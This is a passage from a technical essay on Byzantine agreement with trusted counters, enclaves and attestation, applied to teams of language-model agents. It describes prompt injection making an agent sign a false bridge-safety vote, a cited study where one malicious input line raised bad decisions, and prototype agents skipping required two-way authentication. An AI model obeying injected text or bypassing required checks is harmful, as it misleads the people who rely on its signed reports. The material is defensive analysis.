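3. Otherwise, the device signs a statement that contains its own identity, the old counter value, the new value and the hash.
4. The device sets its counter to 7 and returns the statement, which the host sends along with the message.

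The receiver checks the certificate, the signature and the hash. Suppose the counter is at 6 and the host requests number 7 for "attack". The signed statement records that the counter went from 6 to 7. If the host then requests number 7 for "retreat", the new statement records that the counter went from 7 to 7. Hosts use such statements only to prove their current count, so receivers don't accept them as new messages.

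A host might also delete its counter and create a new one that starts at zero. The device gives each counter an identifying number that it never reuses, so a receiver can see that the new counter isn't the one it has been following.

### A log that the host can't rewrite

*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposed a trusted log two years before TrInc. The host can add entries, look them up and discard old ones, but can't replace them. Each entry has a number and a hash that covers the entries before it. To prove that "attack" is entry 7, the host requests a signed statement from the log.

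A log can also stop a host from hiding recent entries. Suppose a file server shows one client the latest changes but gives another an older version. The second client can send the server a random number and request a signed statement containing both that number and the log's last entry. The server can't reuse an old statement, because it would contain a different number. Levin and colleagues later showed that their counter can provide the same log while keeping most of the storage outside the trusted device.

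### Why 2t + 1 replicas are enough

Both devices were designed mainly for replicated services. Chun and colleagues give an example with four replicas running PBFT, two of which are traitors. The traitors back one request in their messages to one honest replica and a different request in their messages to the other. If every vote must come with a statement from the sender's log, the traitors can't vote for both requests in the same log position.

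Without trusted devices, a group needs 3t + 1 members to tolerate t traitors, because any two sets of signatures large enough for a decision must share an honest member. Trusted devices prevent even a traitor from signing two different values under the same number, so the sets only need to share one member, honest or not. In a group of 2t + 1, any two sets of t + 1 share a member, and the t + 1 honest members can form such a set without help from traitors. Tolerating two traitors therefore takes five members instead of seven.

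Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, used this principle in a protocol called MinBFT. One replica acts as leader, and the others replace it if it stops making progress. A request normally goes through these steps:

1. A client sends a signed request to all replicas.
2. The leader's device assigns the request its next number, and the leader sends the numbered request to the other replicas.
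3. Each replica checks the number and sends the others a confirmation, numbered by its own device.
4. A replica carries out the request once it has confirmations from t + 1 replicas.
5. The client accepts a result that t + 1 replicas report, since at least one of them is honest.

Unique numbers alone don't prevent equivocation. A faulty leader could sign "attack" as message 7 and "retreat" as message 8, then send only message 7 to one replica and only message 8 to another. MinBFT replicas therefore process each sender's messages in order, without gaps. A replica that receives message 8 waits for message 7, which can only be "attack".

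These devices matter most on partially synchronous networks, where signatures alone leave the limit on faulty parties at one third. Yandamuri, Abraham and colleagues report in *Communication-Efficient BFT Protocols Using Small Trusted Hardware to Tolerate Minority Corruption* that hardware that prevents equivocation raises the limit to one half on both these and asynchronous networks. It can't go higher, because one half is also the limit when faulty parties only crash.

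The slowdown can be small. When Chun and colleagues ran a file system on PBFT with a software version of their log, the file system was about 4% slower than on ordinary PBFT.

### Why preventing equivocation is not enough

In 2012, Clement, Junqueira and colleagues proved in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* that preventing equivocation does not by itself close the gap between 3t + 1 and 2t + 1, which Levin and colleagues had attributed entirely to equivocation. A traitor can still send everyone the same false message. On an asynchronous network without signatures, even broadcast requires n > 3t with equivocation prevented.

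Consider a commander A and two lieutenants, B and C, on a network with authenticated channels but no signatures. Compare two cases:

- A orders "retreat" and crashes after B has received the order and decided to retreat. C hears nothing from A. Since B is honest and has decided, C must eventually make the same decision, based only on what B says.
- A is honest and orders "attack", but its messages to C are slow. B is a traitor and behaves as if A had ordered "retreat". C hears exactly what it heard in the first case, so it retreats while A attacks.

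A trusted counter doesn't stop B in the second case, because B can give the same false report to everyone. If A signs its orders, B can't show C an order to retreat. But signatures alone fail on a slow network, because a traitor can sign different messages for parties that can't compare them in time. Clement and colleagues show that trusted counters and signatures work when combined.

Their general method converts any protocol that tolerates crashes into one that tolerates the same number of traitors, without adding parties. Each message carries a number from the trusted device and all the signed messages that its sender has sent and received. The recipient reruns the sender's program on those inputs and accepts the message only if the program would have produced it. A traitor can then send only what an honest party could have sent, or stay silent. The method is impractical because messages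 keep growing and recipients repeat almost all of each other's work.

The devices can also use shared secret keys in place of public-key signatures. Normally a shared-key tag can't prove to a third party who sent a message. But TrInc and one version of MinBFT keep the keys inside the devices, where the hosts can't use them to make false tags. If B forwards A's tagged message, C can have its own device check the tag.

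A traitor with a trusted counter can still choose who receives its message. *Securing Distributed Business Process Model Execution* (Madsen, 2023) calls this limited guarantee weak non-equivocation. Under strong non-equivocation, a message goes either to every intended recipient or to none. The strong form is enough for broadcast, but the weak form provides only crusader agreement, in which some honest parties may conclude that the sender is faulty. The last-round attack needs only one signed value, so preventing it still requires the signature chains of the Dolev–Strong protocol.

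### How remote attestation works

A trusted counter controls how a host numbers its messages, but the host still chooses what they say. Other trusted hardware can show which program produced a message. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the rest of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or change. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running in it:

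1. The processor computes a hash of the code loaded into the enclave. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The program creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the enclave. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the program's public key and a random number chosen by the verifier.
3. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the processor's key to the manufacturer's root key.
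4. The verifier compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects. If they match, it accepts messages signed with the program's key.

The random number shows that the statement is new. A trusted counter can also run inside an enclave. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) describes remote attestation as a way for others to learn the counter's public key.

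Signatures, trusted counters and attestation support three different claims about a message:

| Claim | What supports it | Effect on the fault limits |
|---|---|---|
| This party signed the message | a signature and a shared key list | On a synchronous network, broadcast goes from t < n/3 to any t < n, and consensus from t < n/3 to t < n/2. On a partially synchronous network, consensus stays at t < n/3. |
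| The party signed only this message under this number | a trusted counter or log, with transferable signatures or tags | On a partially synchronous network, consensus goes from t < n/3 to t < n/2. The synchronous limits stay the same. |
| This code produced the message | remote attestation and a key held in the enclave | If faults are reduced to crashes and lost messages, consensus tolerates t < n/2 on a partially synchronous network. On a synchronous network it tolerates any t < n, provided that the inputs are true. |

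### Whether attested code leaves only crashes

Madsen, Gaub and colleagues, in *Transforming byzantine faults using a trusted execution environment*, describe how to get the effect in the last row. Each party runs the entire protocol in an enclave. After remote attestation, the enclaves receive a shared secret key, which they use to tag every message. If a host sends a message of its own or alters one from the enclave, the tag is wrong and the recipient discards the message. Tampering with the enclave is supposed to destroy the key. The host can still switch off the machine or block its messages, so the protocol must tolerate crashes and lost messages.

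This conversion has much less overhead than the one by Clement and colleagues. It adds only a short tag to each message, needs no reruns and also works for randomized protocols. *Recipe* (2025) likewise uses enclaves to run existing crash-tolerant protocols on untrusted cloud machines without changing their core logic.

Madsen later found a gap in the conversion. All the enclaves share one key, so a correct tag shows that approved code produced a message, but not which party ran the code or when. Suppose each party sends out a value in round 1 and then, in round 2, forwards the lowest value it has received. A faulty host can shut down its enclave after round 1 and pass off any tagged message it has received as its own round 2 message, even if a lower value exists. Naming the sender in each message prevents this particular attack, and Madsen also suggests giving each enclave its own signing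 key.

If the conversion works and the inputs are true, consensus on a synchronous network no longer needs an honest majority. Each party can broadcast its input with the Dolev–Strong protocol, and all can then output the first nonblank entry on the resulting list. Faulty hosts can leave blanks but can't make up entries. If every party has the same input, that input is the output, even if only one party stays up. Consensus still takes t + 1 rounds in the worst case, because the lower bound on rounds holds even when the only faults are crashes.

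### Restoring an old state

A counter in an enclave has to survive a power cut, so the enclave saves its value on the host's disk. Encryption stops the host from changing the saved value but not from keeping old copies. Suppose the host keeps a copy from when the counter was at 6 and then gets "attack" signed as message 7. It restarts the machine, restores the old copy and gets "retreat" signed as message 7 too. The enclave can't detect such a rollback, as Keshavarzi notes in *TEE Is Not a Healer* (2025). According to *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023), early protocols assumed chips that store the counter permanently in hardware, but later designs based on enclaves largely did not address the problem.

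An enclave can use a permanent hardware counter to check whether its saved state is current. *Chimera* (2026) explains that the order of the two operations then matters:

- If the enclave increases the counter first and the machine crashes before it saves its state, the two no longer match. After a restart, this looks the same as an attack, so the enclave can't recover.
- If the enclave saves its state first, the host can make it save several different states before the counter increases, and later restore whichever one it prefers.

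The other replicas can instead help a restarted one recover. In *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016), a device that has restarted unexpectedly can resume only after t + 1 other replicas send it consistent signed records of its count. For replicated storage, an easier task than consensus, Keshavarzi gives a recovery method that needs neither a hardware counter nor a reliable disk. The method tolerates the rollback of any number of replicas, as long as rollbacks don't happen too often.

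One protocol discussed in *Vivisecting the Dissection* applies a stricter rule and treats a restarted device as permanently crashed. This prevents the attack, but every restart counts toward the fault limit.

### Attacks on enclaves

Whether physical attacks matter depends on who might be faulty. Chun and colleagues describe one situation in which a bank owns all the replicas and worries only about malicious software, so it can lock the machines away. In the other situation they describe, the replicas belong to different owners, any of whom may be a traitor with physical access to their own device. Veronese and colleagues acknowledge that this second situation is a weakness of MinBFT, because protecting hardware from someone who can handle it is "at best complicated".

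In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets from enclaves through a machine's memory hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a full fix requires changes to how processors encrypt memory. It adds that machines in guarded data centres are better protected, because both attacks require someone to install equipment on the machine.

Physical security is not always enough. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys. The paper also reports that TEE.fail can extract a key on which Intel's attestation depends.

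A stolen attestation key does more damage than one enclave's leaked data because its holder can sign a false statement that approved code is running in an enclave, even if no enclave exists. The verifier's checks all succeed, and the holder can then lie and equivocate like any other traitor. Madsen concluded in 2023 that enclaves were not yet mature enough to secure critical systems, and the later attacks support that judgement where owners may be hostile.

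### Relying on one manufacturer

Even if nobody attacks the machines, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. For AMD's system, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists four assumptions: the chips contain no backdoors, AMD keeps its root keys safe, the security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws, and AMD's servers supply genuine certificates. A failure in any of these could affect many parties at once, but a fault limit is useful only if more faults than it allows are unlikely to occur together.

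Protocols that use trusted devices to reduce the number of replicas are especially fragile when a device is broken. Suppose 101 replicas run MinBFT, which should tolerate 50 traitors. If the leader is the only traitor but its device is broken, it can sign two requests with the same number and send one to each half of the 100 honest replicas. While messages between the halves are delayed, each half has 51 signatures, including the leader's, and carries out a different request. An ordinary protocol for 100 replicas without trusted hardware can fail this way only if there are at least 34 traitors.

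A group can instead keep the larger number of replicas and use the devices as extra protection. Chun and colleagues' simpler protocol adds trusted logs only to the replies that replicas send to clients. With 100 replicas, it stays safe with up to 33 traitors even if the logs fail, because it then relies on ordinary PBFT for safety. If the logs work, clients never accept conflicting results with up to 66 traitors, although the service may stop.

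### Correct code with false inputs

Attestation identifies the code the processor loaded but does not show that the code is correct. If all parties run the same approved program, they also share its bugs. Veronese and colleagues therefore call for replicas with different software, and a verifier would then need a list of several approved measurements.

A correct program can also receive false information. Madsen gives the example of a company that must install new security software before a partner will share confidential documents. An outside firm has to certify the installation. The firm can record a certificate in an attested program without having installed anything, and the program will process it correctly.

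If faulty hosts can enter false inputs, consensus is again possible only when fewer than half of the hosts are faulty. When half of the hosts enter 0 and the other half enter 1, the attested programs can't determine which inputs are true, even if every enclave is intact. Attestation helps more when a program can check its input, for example by verifying the signature on a payment.

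## Whether identity systems for AI agents meet the protocols' assumptions

AI agents can run the signed protocols if each agent can sign messages and check the others' signatures. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next steps and can carry them out, for example by calling other software or messaging other agents. Several systems now give agents keys, but mostly to control access to data and services, which requires less than reaching agreement when some agents may be traitors.

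### How agents get keys and credentials

Many agents have no identity of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys (secret strings that give access to a service). NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people also share their own login details with agents. In either case, the service can't tell which agent or person is using it.

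The most complete alternative combines two web standards, decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials. A DID is a name that an agent or its owner creates without a central registry. It leads to a document that contains the agent's public keys and is often stored on a distributed ledger, a record that many computers maintain together. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of a DID, such as who owns an agent or which model it uses.

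Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different organisations find and message each other. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, address and skills. In version 1.0, publishers may sign their cards and clients should check any signature they find, but operators decide which signers to trust, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the verifier fetches the public key from an address given with the signature. A valid signature therefore shows that the card comes from whoever controls that key, but not that the agent has the skills listed on the card.

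In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose that bots sign their ordinary web requests. Each request includes the location of a directory of the signer's keys. The proposal became a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force in September 2026 but is not yet a standard. Inside companies, a more mature framework called SPIFFE gives each running program a short-lived certificate after checking properties such as its software image. Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block uses SPIFFE in production.

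NIST is still planning a demonstration project on agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked in February whether agent identities should be fixed or last for only one task, and how to issue and revoke agents' keys. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The first phase covers agents inside companies and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the most likely to be traitors.

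### A prototype with four agents

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a small system built to test whether agents from different organisations could identify each other. The system has two security domains, each with two agents, one of which issues credentials. The domains use different software frameworks, and a public test ledger stores the agents' public keys.

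Language models can't compute signatures themselves, so external tools create and check them. But the language model decides when to use each tool and what data to give it. It follows a procedure written in ordinary language:

1. The program that deploys a new agent gives it a basic credential, which states little more than that it is an agent.
2. The new agent and its domain's issuing agent authenticate each other by exchanging signed credentials.
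3. The issuing agent gives the new agent a fuller credential, which may state its role and what it is allowed to do.
4. The new agent and an agent from the other domain authenticate each other over A2A with their fuller credentials. Basic credentials wouldn't work here, because the other domain doesn't have the key needed to check them.

The researchers ran steps 2 and 3 a hundred times in each domain and step 4 ten times for each of several OpenAI models. With GPT-4.1, step 4 and the steps in one domain succeeded nearly every time. The success rate in the other domain was low, although the instructions were almost identical, partly because the two frameworks supplied the tools differently.

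The failed runs had several other causes:

- Agents altered credentials while passing them on, for instance by omitting a field or misspelling one, so the signatures no longer matched.
- Agents lost track of data they had already received and asked for it again.
- Agents waited forever for more data after authenticating, instead of moving on to the next step.
- Two agents disagreed about which step they had reached and sent messages in the wrong order.

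In one incident that affected security, an agent failed to authenticate itself. Both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough to go ahead with the credential, although their instructions required it in both directions.

In an agreement protocol, all these agents would count as faulty, though none was malicious. An altered credential has the same effect as a missing message, because the receiver has to reject it. Skipping authentication is worse because it removes the protection altogether, even if the signatures are unforgeable.

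These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so newer ones would probably make fewer copying mistakes. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues nevertheless plan to move the handling of credentials into ordinary code. The model would still decide when to start a conversation and which credentials to share, and would interpret claims written in natural language. The same division would suit the Dolev–Strong protocol, since ordinary code can count signatures and enforce deadlines.

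### Checking the model and tools behind a key

A credential is only as reliable as the checks behind it. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the issuer test the agent before signing anything about it.

The issuer checks the model with a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model's developer builds into its output. Anyone can detect the pattern with public information, but only someone with the developer's secret can produce it. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and looks for the watermark in the reply. It also sends test queries to each tool the agent claims to have and runs standard benchmarks to measure the agent's abilities. The issuer records the results of these checks in the credential.

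When agents meet, they authenticate each other and then run two further checks. In the first, an agent completes a small task within a time limit, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash with named tools. This shows that the agent is running and can use the tools. In the second, both agents compute a hash of their conversation so far. If the hashes differ, one of them has lost or changed part of it.

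The watermark test shows that the agent could obtain one reply from the model it names, but not that it will use that model later. An operator could forward the test prompt to an expensive model and use a cheaper one for everything else. The security proof also assumes that the issuer and the agent's controller, who creates its keys, set up the identity correctly. If the controller is a traitor, the credential may be false from the start.

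### What agent identities already provide

Identity systems for AI agents stop outsiders from impersonating members. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker without an agent's private key has only a negligible chance of passing as that agent, provided that signatures are unforgeable and identifiers are unique. Suppose five agents vote on whether a bridge is safe, and an attacker on the network sends a vote in the name of agent 3. If the agents sign their votes with their own keys, the others discard the false vote. If all five share one API key, they can't tell the false vote from a real one.

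Signatures also let others trace a statement to the key that signed it. If agent 3 signs "safe" and the bridge collapses, everyone can see that agent 3's key approved the bridge. In Ramil and colleagues' framework, another credential can link the agent to a responsible person. It might state that Alice owns the agent and that the agent may trade up to $50,000 until the end of the year. If the agent signs contradictory votes, the group can exclude all of Alice's agents, which makes it harder for her to return with a new key.

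Attribution is harder when one agent passes work to another. Otsuka and colleagues report that no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action at the third or fourth step of such a chain. The signature still identifies the last agent's key, but may not identify the person responsible for its use.

### One key per party, and the same list for all

The protocols start with a fixed list of parties, each with its own key. Anyone can add to a ledger of DIDs, so it is not such a list. Xu and colleagues estimate that registering a DID costs $0.88 on Ethereum. If ten honest agents admit anyone with a DID, an attacker can add ten agents for about $9, and the group loses the honest majority it needs for consensus. Signed broadcast would still work, but it would take at least 11 rounds.

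Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their proof against impersonation doesn't cover mass creation of identities. They rely on the cost of registration to prevent this, but $9 is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. A group can instead require a credential from an issuer that admits only one agent per organisation, but must then trust the issuer to enforce that rule.

Some identity systems have too few keys. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots Drafts*, by thibmeu, explains that in the proposal for signed web requests, the key belongs to the bot's provider. If a provider runs a thousand agents on one key, they count as a single party in the agreement protocol. SPIFFE can instead give each running copy its own certificate, but certificates may expire during a long run. Whoever organises a run therefore has to decide which keys belong to it.

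All honest parties must also have the same list of keys. A shared ledger nearly provides this, but agents can replace their keys at any time. A dishonest sender could change its key after one party has looked it up and before another does. The two parties would then have different keys for the sender, and Borcherding showed that the one-third bound returns in that situation.

Ramil and colleagues require parties to read only entries that the ledger has finalised and never to rely on a local copy. To save time, AgentDID's software keeps local copies of the keys it looks up, which is reasonable for a conversation between two agents but risky in a broadcast. An organiser can avoid the problem by recording all of a run's members and their keys in one finalised ledger entry.

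The computers that maintain the ledger must agree on its contents, so the ledger has its own fault limit. Ramil and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of these computers are faulty. Ten agents can therefore tolerate nine traitors in a broadcast only if the ledger stays within that limit while the agents obtain their keys. In the prototype, neither domain runs any of the ledger's computers, so the agents depend entirely on outsiders to keep the ledger within its limit. Like Borcherding's trusted server, a ledger that is still available during the run could also help the agents agree directly.

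Keys from an ordinary web server give weaker protection. The owner of an Agent Card or a bot may control the server that supplies its keys, and that server can give different keys to different visitors.

### Who can use a key and who can check a signature

The usual guarantees cover only parties whose keys nobody else can use. NIST reports that agents' keys and access tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. The prototype stored its private keys in ordinary files for simplicity. Gordon and colleagues showed that if the guarantee must also cover the owner of a stolen key, even one such key can sharply lower the number of traitors a broadcast can tolerate.

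AgentDID limits the damage from key theft by giving each agent two keys, one for signing and one that can replace the signing key if it is stolen. But the agent's owner creates both keys and could keep copies, so a dishonest owner could sign messages that the agent never produced. The agent and its owner therefore count as one party in the protocols, and that party is honest only if both are.

Anyone can check a signature made with a key on the ledger, but the agreement protocols require each agent to sign its votes. In most of these systems, an agent signs something at the start of a conversation or request to show who it is. Suppose agent A authenticates itself to B and says "safe", then authenticates itself to C and says "unsafe". If A signed only its credentials, B can't prove to C what A said. The agents have authenticated channels but no signed votes, so the one-third bound still applies.

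The signature on an Agent Card has the same limitation, because it covers only the agent's description. When both sides of an encrypted connection present certificates, each can identify the other, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that this identity is lost when another program relays the message.

For a signed broadcast, each agent must sign the value itself together with an identifier for the run, and pass on the earlier signatures unchanged. The existing tools can do this. In the prototype's design, agents can issue credentials with claims in ordinary language, so an agent could sign "run 7: the bridge is unsafe" as a credential. Ordinary code would have to copy the signed text, because a single misspelling by the language model would invalidate the signature.

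### Deadlines and the number of faulty agents

Identity systems do not guarantee when messages will arrive. In the prototype, ledger lookups and the tools' own work took less than 1% of the total time, and waiting for the language models took nearly all the rest. A2A conversations also had unexplained delays at the end. An honest agent that waits too long for its model misses the deadline and counts as faulty.

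In AgentDID's tests, authentication and the two later checks together took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or fifty pairs ran them at once. Repeating them in every round of a Dolev–Strong broadcast would add about two minutes over nine rounds and 22 minutes over 99. Agents can avoid most of this delay by authenticating once before the run and then only signing messages. But 13.5 seconds is an average, and the protocol needs a limit on delivery time that honest messages never exceed. AgentDID's timed task shows that an agent is responding now but doesn't guarantee that its next message will arrive on time.

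No identity system can limit the number of faulty parties. An agent with a perfect credential can still lie, and ten agents with different keys may have the same owner. Credentials that list each agent's owner and model can help a group choose members that are less likely to fail together, because the group can require different owners and more than one model. Ramil and colleagues note that many agents can share the same model, so their model hashes would match. A flaw in that model could make all of them faulty at once, even if each has its own key and an honest owner.

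### An agent that obeys text it has read

An agent can also go wrong while its key, credential and attested program remain valid. The table covers four cases and shows which of the three would reveal the problem in each.

| Case | Signature | Credential | Attestation | Counts towards t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that the agent reads takes control of it | only if it signs conflicting messages | no | no | yes |
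| Two honest copies share a key and disagree | shows the conflict but not the cause | no | only if each copy has its own attested key | yes, as one party |
| An agent restored from a backup contradicts itself | shows the conflict but not the cause | no | not without protection against old states | yes |
| The operator swaps the model behind the key | no | not if it predates the swap | only if it covers the model | only if the agent breaks the protocol or gives false inputs |

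The first case is prompt injection. Suppose five agents assess a bridge from inspection records, and one record contains a hidden instruction to report "safe". An agent reads the record, follows the instruction and signs "safe" with its own key. Otsuka and colleagues point out that every cryptographic check still succeeds. Attestation also succeeds, because the program hasn't changed and the attacker's text arrived as ordinary data.

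Counting this agent as honest would weaken the guarantee, even if ordinary code handles its messages, so that it follows every step of the protocol and merely has a bad input. The honest inputs would then be four for "unsafe" and one for "safe", and consensus would allow either output. If the agent counts as faulty, the four honest agents are unanimous, and a protocol that tolerates one traitor must output "unsafe".

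A group should therefore count agents that might obey such text as potentially faulty when it chooses t. If three of the five read the same record and obey it, the attacker controls a majority without stealing a key. In a broadcast, the honest agents still agree, but if the attacker controls the sender, they may agree on the attacker's value.

### Two copies with one key

Suppose an operator runs two copies of an agent to handle more work and gives both the same key. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so one copy signs "safe" and the other signs "unsafe" in the same run. Anyone who sees both signatures has what looks like proof of equivocation. If the group confiscates the deposits of members that equivocate, the operator loses money although neither copy lied.

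The credential doesn't help, because both copies present the same one. AgentDID's comparison of conversations may not help either. If one copy has talked only to B and the other only to C, each copy's record matches its partner's, so both checks succeed.

The group can judge a party only by what its key signs, so it has to count the two copies as one faulty party. It could instead treat one copy as the honest member and the other as an outsider with a stolen key. But if the protocol also has to protect the honest member, the lower limit for stolen keys applies.

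The copies can avoid the problem by each having its own key or by signing through one trusted counter. Attestation can tie each key to a separate enclave, but it doesn't show how many copies exist, because an operator can run the same program in enclaves on many machines. If the copies have separate keys, the group must also decide whether one operator may have two votes.

### An agent restored from a backup

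Suppose an agent signs "unsafe" in run 7, sends it to one other agent and then crashes. The operator restores it from the previous night's backup. The agent has no record of its earlier vote, so it assesses the bridge again and signs "safe".

As with the two copies, the signatures reveal a contradiction but not its cause. The credential remains valid because the owner, key and model haven't changed. Attestation doesn't reveal the rollback either, but a trusted counter that the restore doesn't reset would prevent the second signature.

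AgentDID's comparison of conversations can catch this case before the agent votes again. The other agent's record includes the first vote, but the restored agent's doesn't, so the hashes differ. The check works only with an agent that took part in the earlier conversation, and it can't expose a traitor that keeps a full record and contradicts itself on purpose.

The restored agent counts towards t because it signed conflicting votes, even though nobody intended any harm. Ordinary code can prevent conflicting votes by blocking all signatures in a run that began before the latest restart. The agent then stays silent for the rest of run 7 and counts only as crashed, which does less damage to a consensus protocol.

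### A different model behind the same key

An operator can replace an agent's model without changing the agent's key. Signatures made with that key remain valid, and so does a credential that an issuer signed before the swap.

One proposed remedy is to include a hash of the model in the agent's identity document, as in Otsuka and colleagues' framework, where any change to the model invalidates the identity. Ramil and colleagues object that the hash in that framework is only a stored label, because nobody checks it while the agent is running. Their objection is sound. Other agents receive the model's answers but not the model, so they can't recompute the hash. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that the model hash in their own framework has the same limitation.

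They therefore also monitor the agent's behaviour, such as how quickly it responds and how often it refuses requests. If a measurement moves too far from its normal value, the system reports a possible swap. For example, an agent that claims to respond within 200 milliseconds but takes 220 would raise a warning. A busy server could also cause the delay, so a warning isn't proof of a swap. Ramil and colleagues show that a swap goes undetected exactly when every measurement stays within its permitted range. An operator who knows the ranges can look for a model that stays within them.

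A verifier could also repeat AgentDID's watermark test during the run, but the operator could again forward the test prompt to the old model. Attestation can give stronger evidence if the model runs inside the enclave and the measurement covers it. But the prototype's agents called OpenAI's models over the internet, so an enclave around one of them would identify the program that sends the prompts, not the model that answers them. Otsuka and colleagues describe another method, SVIP, which derives a signal from a model's internal calculations to show which model produced an answer.

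After the swap, the agent counts towards t if the new model makes it report falsely or miss deadlines. If it still follows the rules and reports its findings truthfully, it is honest, because the agreement protocols don't require any particular model. A group that chose its members for their different models can also lose the protection of that variety without any agent becoming faulty. If ten operators all switch to the same cheaper model, hidden text that takes control of one agent may take control of all ten.

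## Signed broadcast in a team of language-model agents

Agents can run a signed broadcast if each has its own keys and they share a key list. For example, a team of five might have a coordinator and four workers that each look after one server. The coordinator decides which version of a program to install, and all four servers must run the same version because they exchange data. Up to three of the five agents may be faulty, so t = 3 and the Dolev–Strong protocol takes four rounds. The default is to change nothing.

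Ordinary code around each model holds the agent's key, signs messages, counts signatures and enforces the deadlines. The coordinator's model writes the instruction and the workers' models carry it out, but no model takes part in the rounds. The rounds can therefore be as short as the network allows. With two-second rounds, the broadcast takes eight seconds.

The coordinator's code should use its model to generate the instruction once and send that text to every worker. If the model generated a separate message for each worker, one might receive "install version 7" and another "please update to version 7". The workers' code compares texts character by character, so an honest coordinator would seem to have signed two conflicting instructions.

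In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by conversation. Each agent started with a number from 0 to 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. With no traitors, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and most of the others ran out of rounds. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Warning the larger model that traitors might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

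Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, but if no agent is faulty, ordinary code can finish this task in one round by taking the lowest number. Berdoz and colleagues also ran the game with attackers, but didn't let them send different numbers to different agents, the attack signed broadcast is designed to stop.

### The four rounds

The coordinator signs a short text such as "run 12: install version 7". The table shows the number of messages when all four workers are honest. In the last column, a faulty coordinator signs version 7 for workers 1 and 2 and version 8 for workers 3 and 4.

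| Round | What the agents' code sends | Messages if the coordinator is honest | Messages if it signs two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coordinator sends a signed instruction to each worker | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Each worker adds its signature and forwards the instruction to the other four agents | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | Each worker forwards the second instruction, now with three signatures | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
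| Total | | 20 | 36 |

If the coordinator is honest, all four workers install version 7. If it signs two versions, every worker has seen both by the end of round 2, and after round 4 they all leave their servers unchanged. Each worker can also show the team's owner two conflicting instructions for run 12, both signed by the coordinator.

The outcome is the same if workers 3 and 4 collude with the coordinator. If the coordinator tells worker 1 to install version 7 and worker 2 to install version 8, these two honest workers forward the instructions to each other in round 2. Each then holds both instructions and changes nothing.

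The accomplices gain nothing by holding the second instruction back until round 4, because it then needs four signatures and the three traitors can supply only three.

The protocol therefore guarantees that all honest workers receive the same instruction or all fall back on the default. If the coordinator is honest, they receive the instruction it signed. Workers with the same instruction may still act differently, because two models can interpret "update the server" in different ways. The instruction should name the exact version to install, preferably with a hash of the file.

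The protocol also doesn't check whether version 7 is a good choice. If hidden text on a web page has led the coordinator's model to choose a compromised version, the coordinator's code still signs the instruction, and every honest worker installs that version.

### Measuring the effect of signatures

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured what signing adds in a team of agents. One agent reads a user's request and lists its requirements, two workers propose settings, and another agent combines the proposals into a decision. Ordinary code checks the decision against the list before the system carries it out. The researchers counted how often the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements.

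In one test, an attacker altered a requirement on its way between agents. With Qwen3-8B and unsigned lists, the system carried out a bad decision in 79.2% of runs. With signed lists it never did, and signing also cut the rate to zero with two other models, from 50.0% and 91.7%. (These runs used shared-key tags, but a later replay with public-key signatures gave the same verdict on every list.)

Signing prevented the bad decisions, but in 97.9% of the signed runs with Qwen3-8B, the system rejected the altered list and stopped without finishing the task. The team of five could have continued, because each worker receives the instruction from several agents and can ignore an altered copy.

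Signatures didn't help when the attack came before signing. Chen and colleagues added one malicious line to the text that the first agent read. Bad decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% of runs with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In all of these bad decisions, the list was already wrong when the code signed it.

Ordinary code can look for such errors before it signs. In a later analysis of the recorded runs, a set of checks blocked all the bad decisions that the malicious line caused. But the checks also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B. Their word lists drew on phrases from the attack, so they would probably do worse against a new one.

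*MIRROR* (2026) also protects against altered messages, but without signatures, so that developers don't have to manage private keys inside agent software. According to Chen and colleagues, it sends a hash of each message over several routes and accepts the version that most routes deliver. It doesn't protect against a compromised agent. Chen and colleagues likewise assume that the agent writing the list in their own system is not compromised, so neither system handles a coordinator that signs two conflicting instructions.

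### Letting the workers vote

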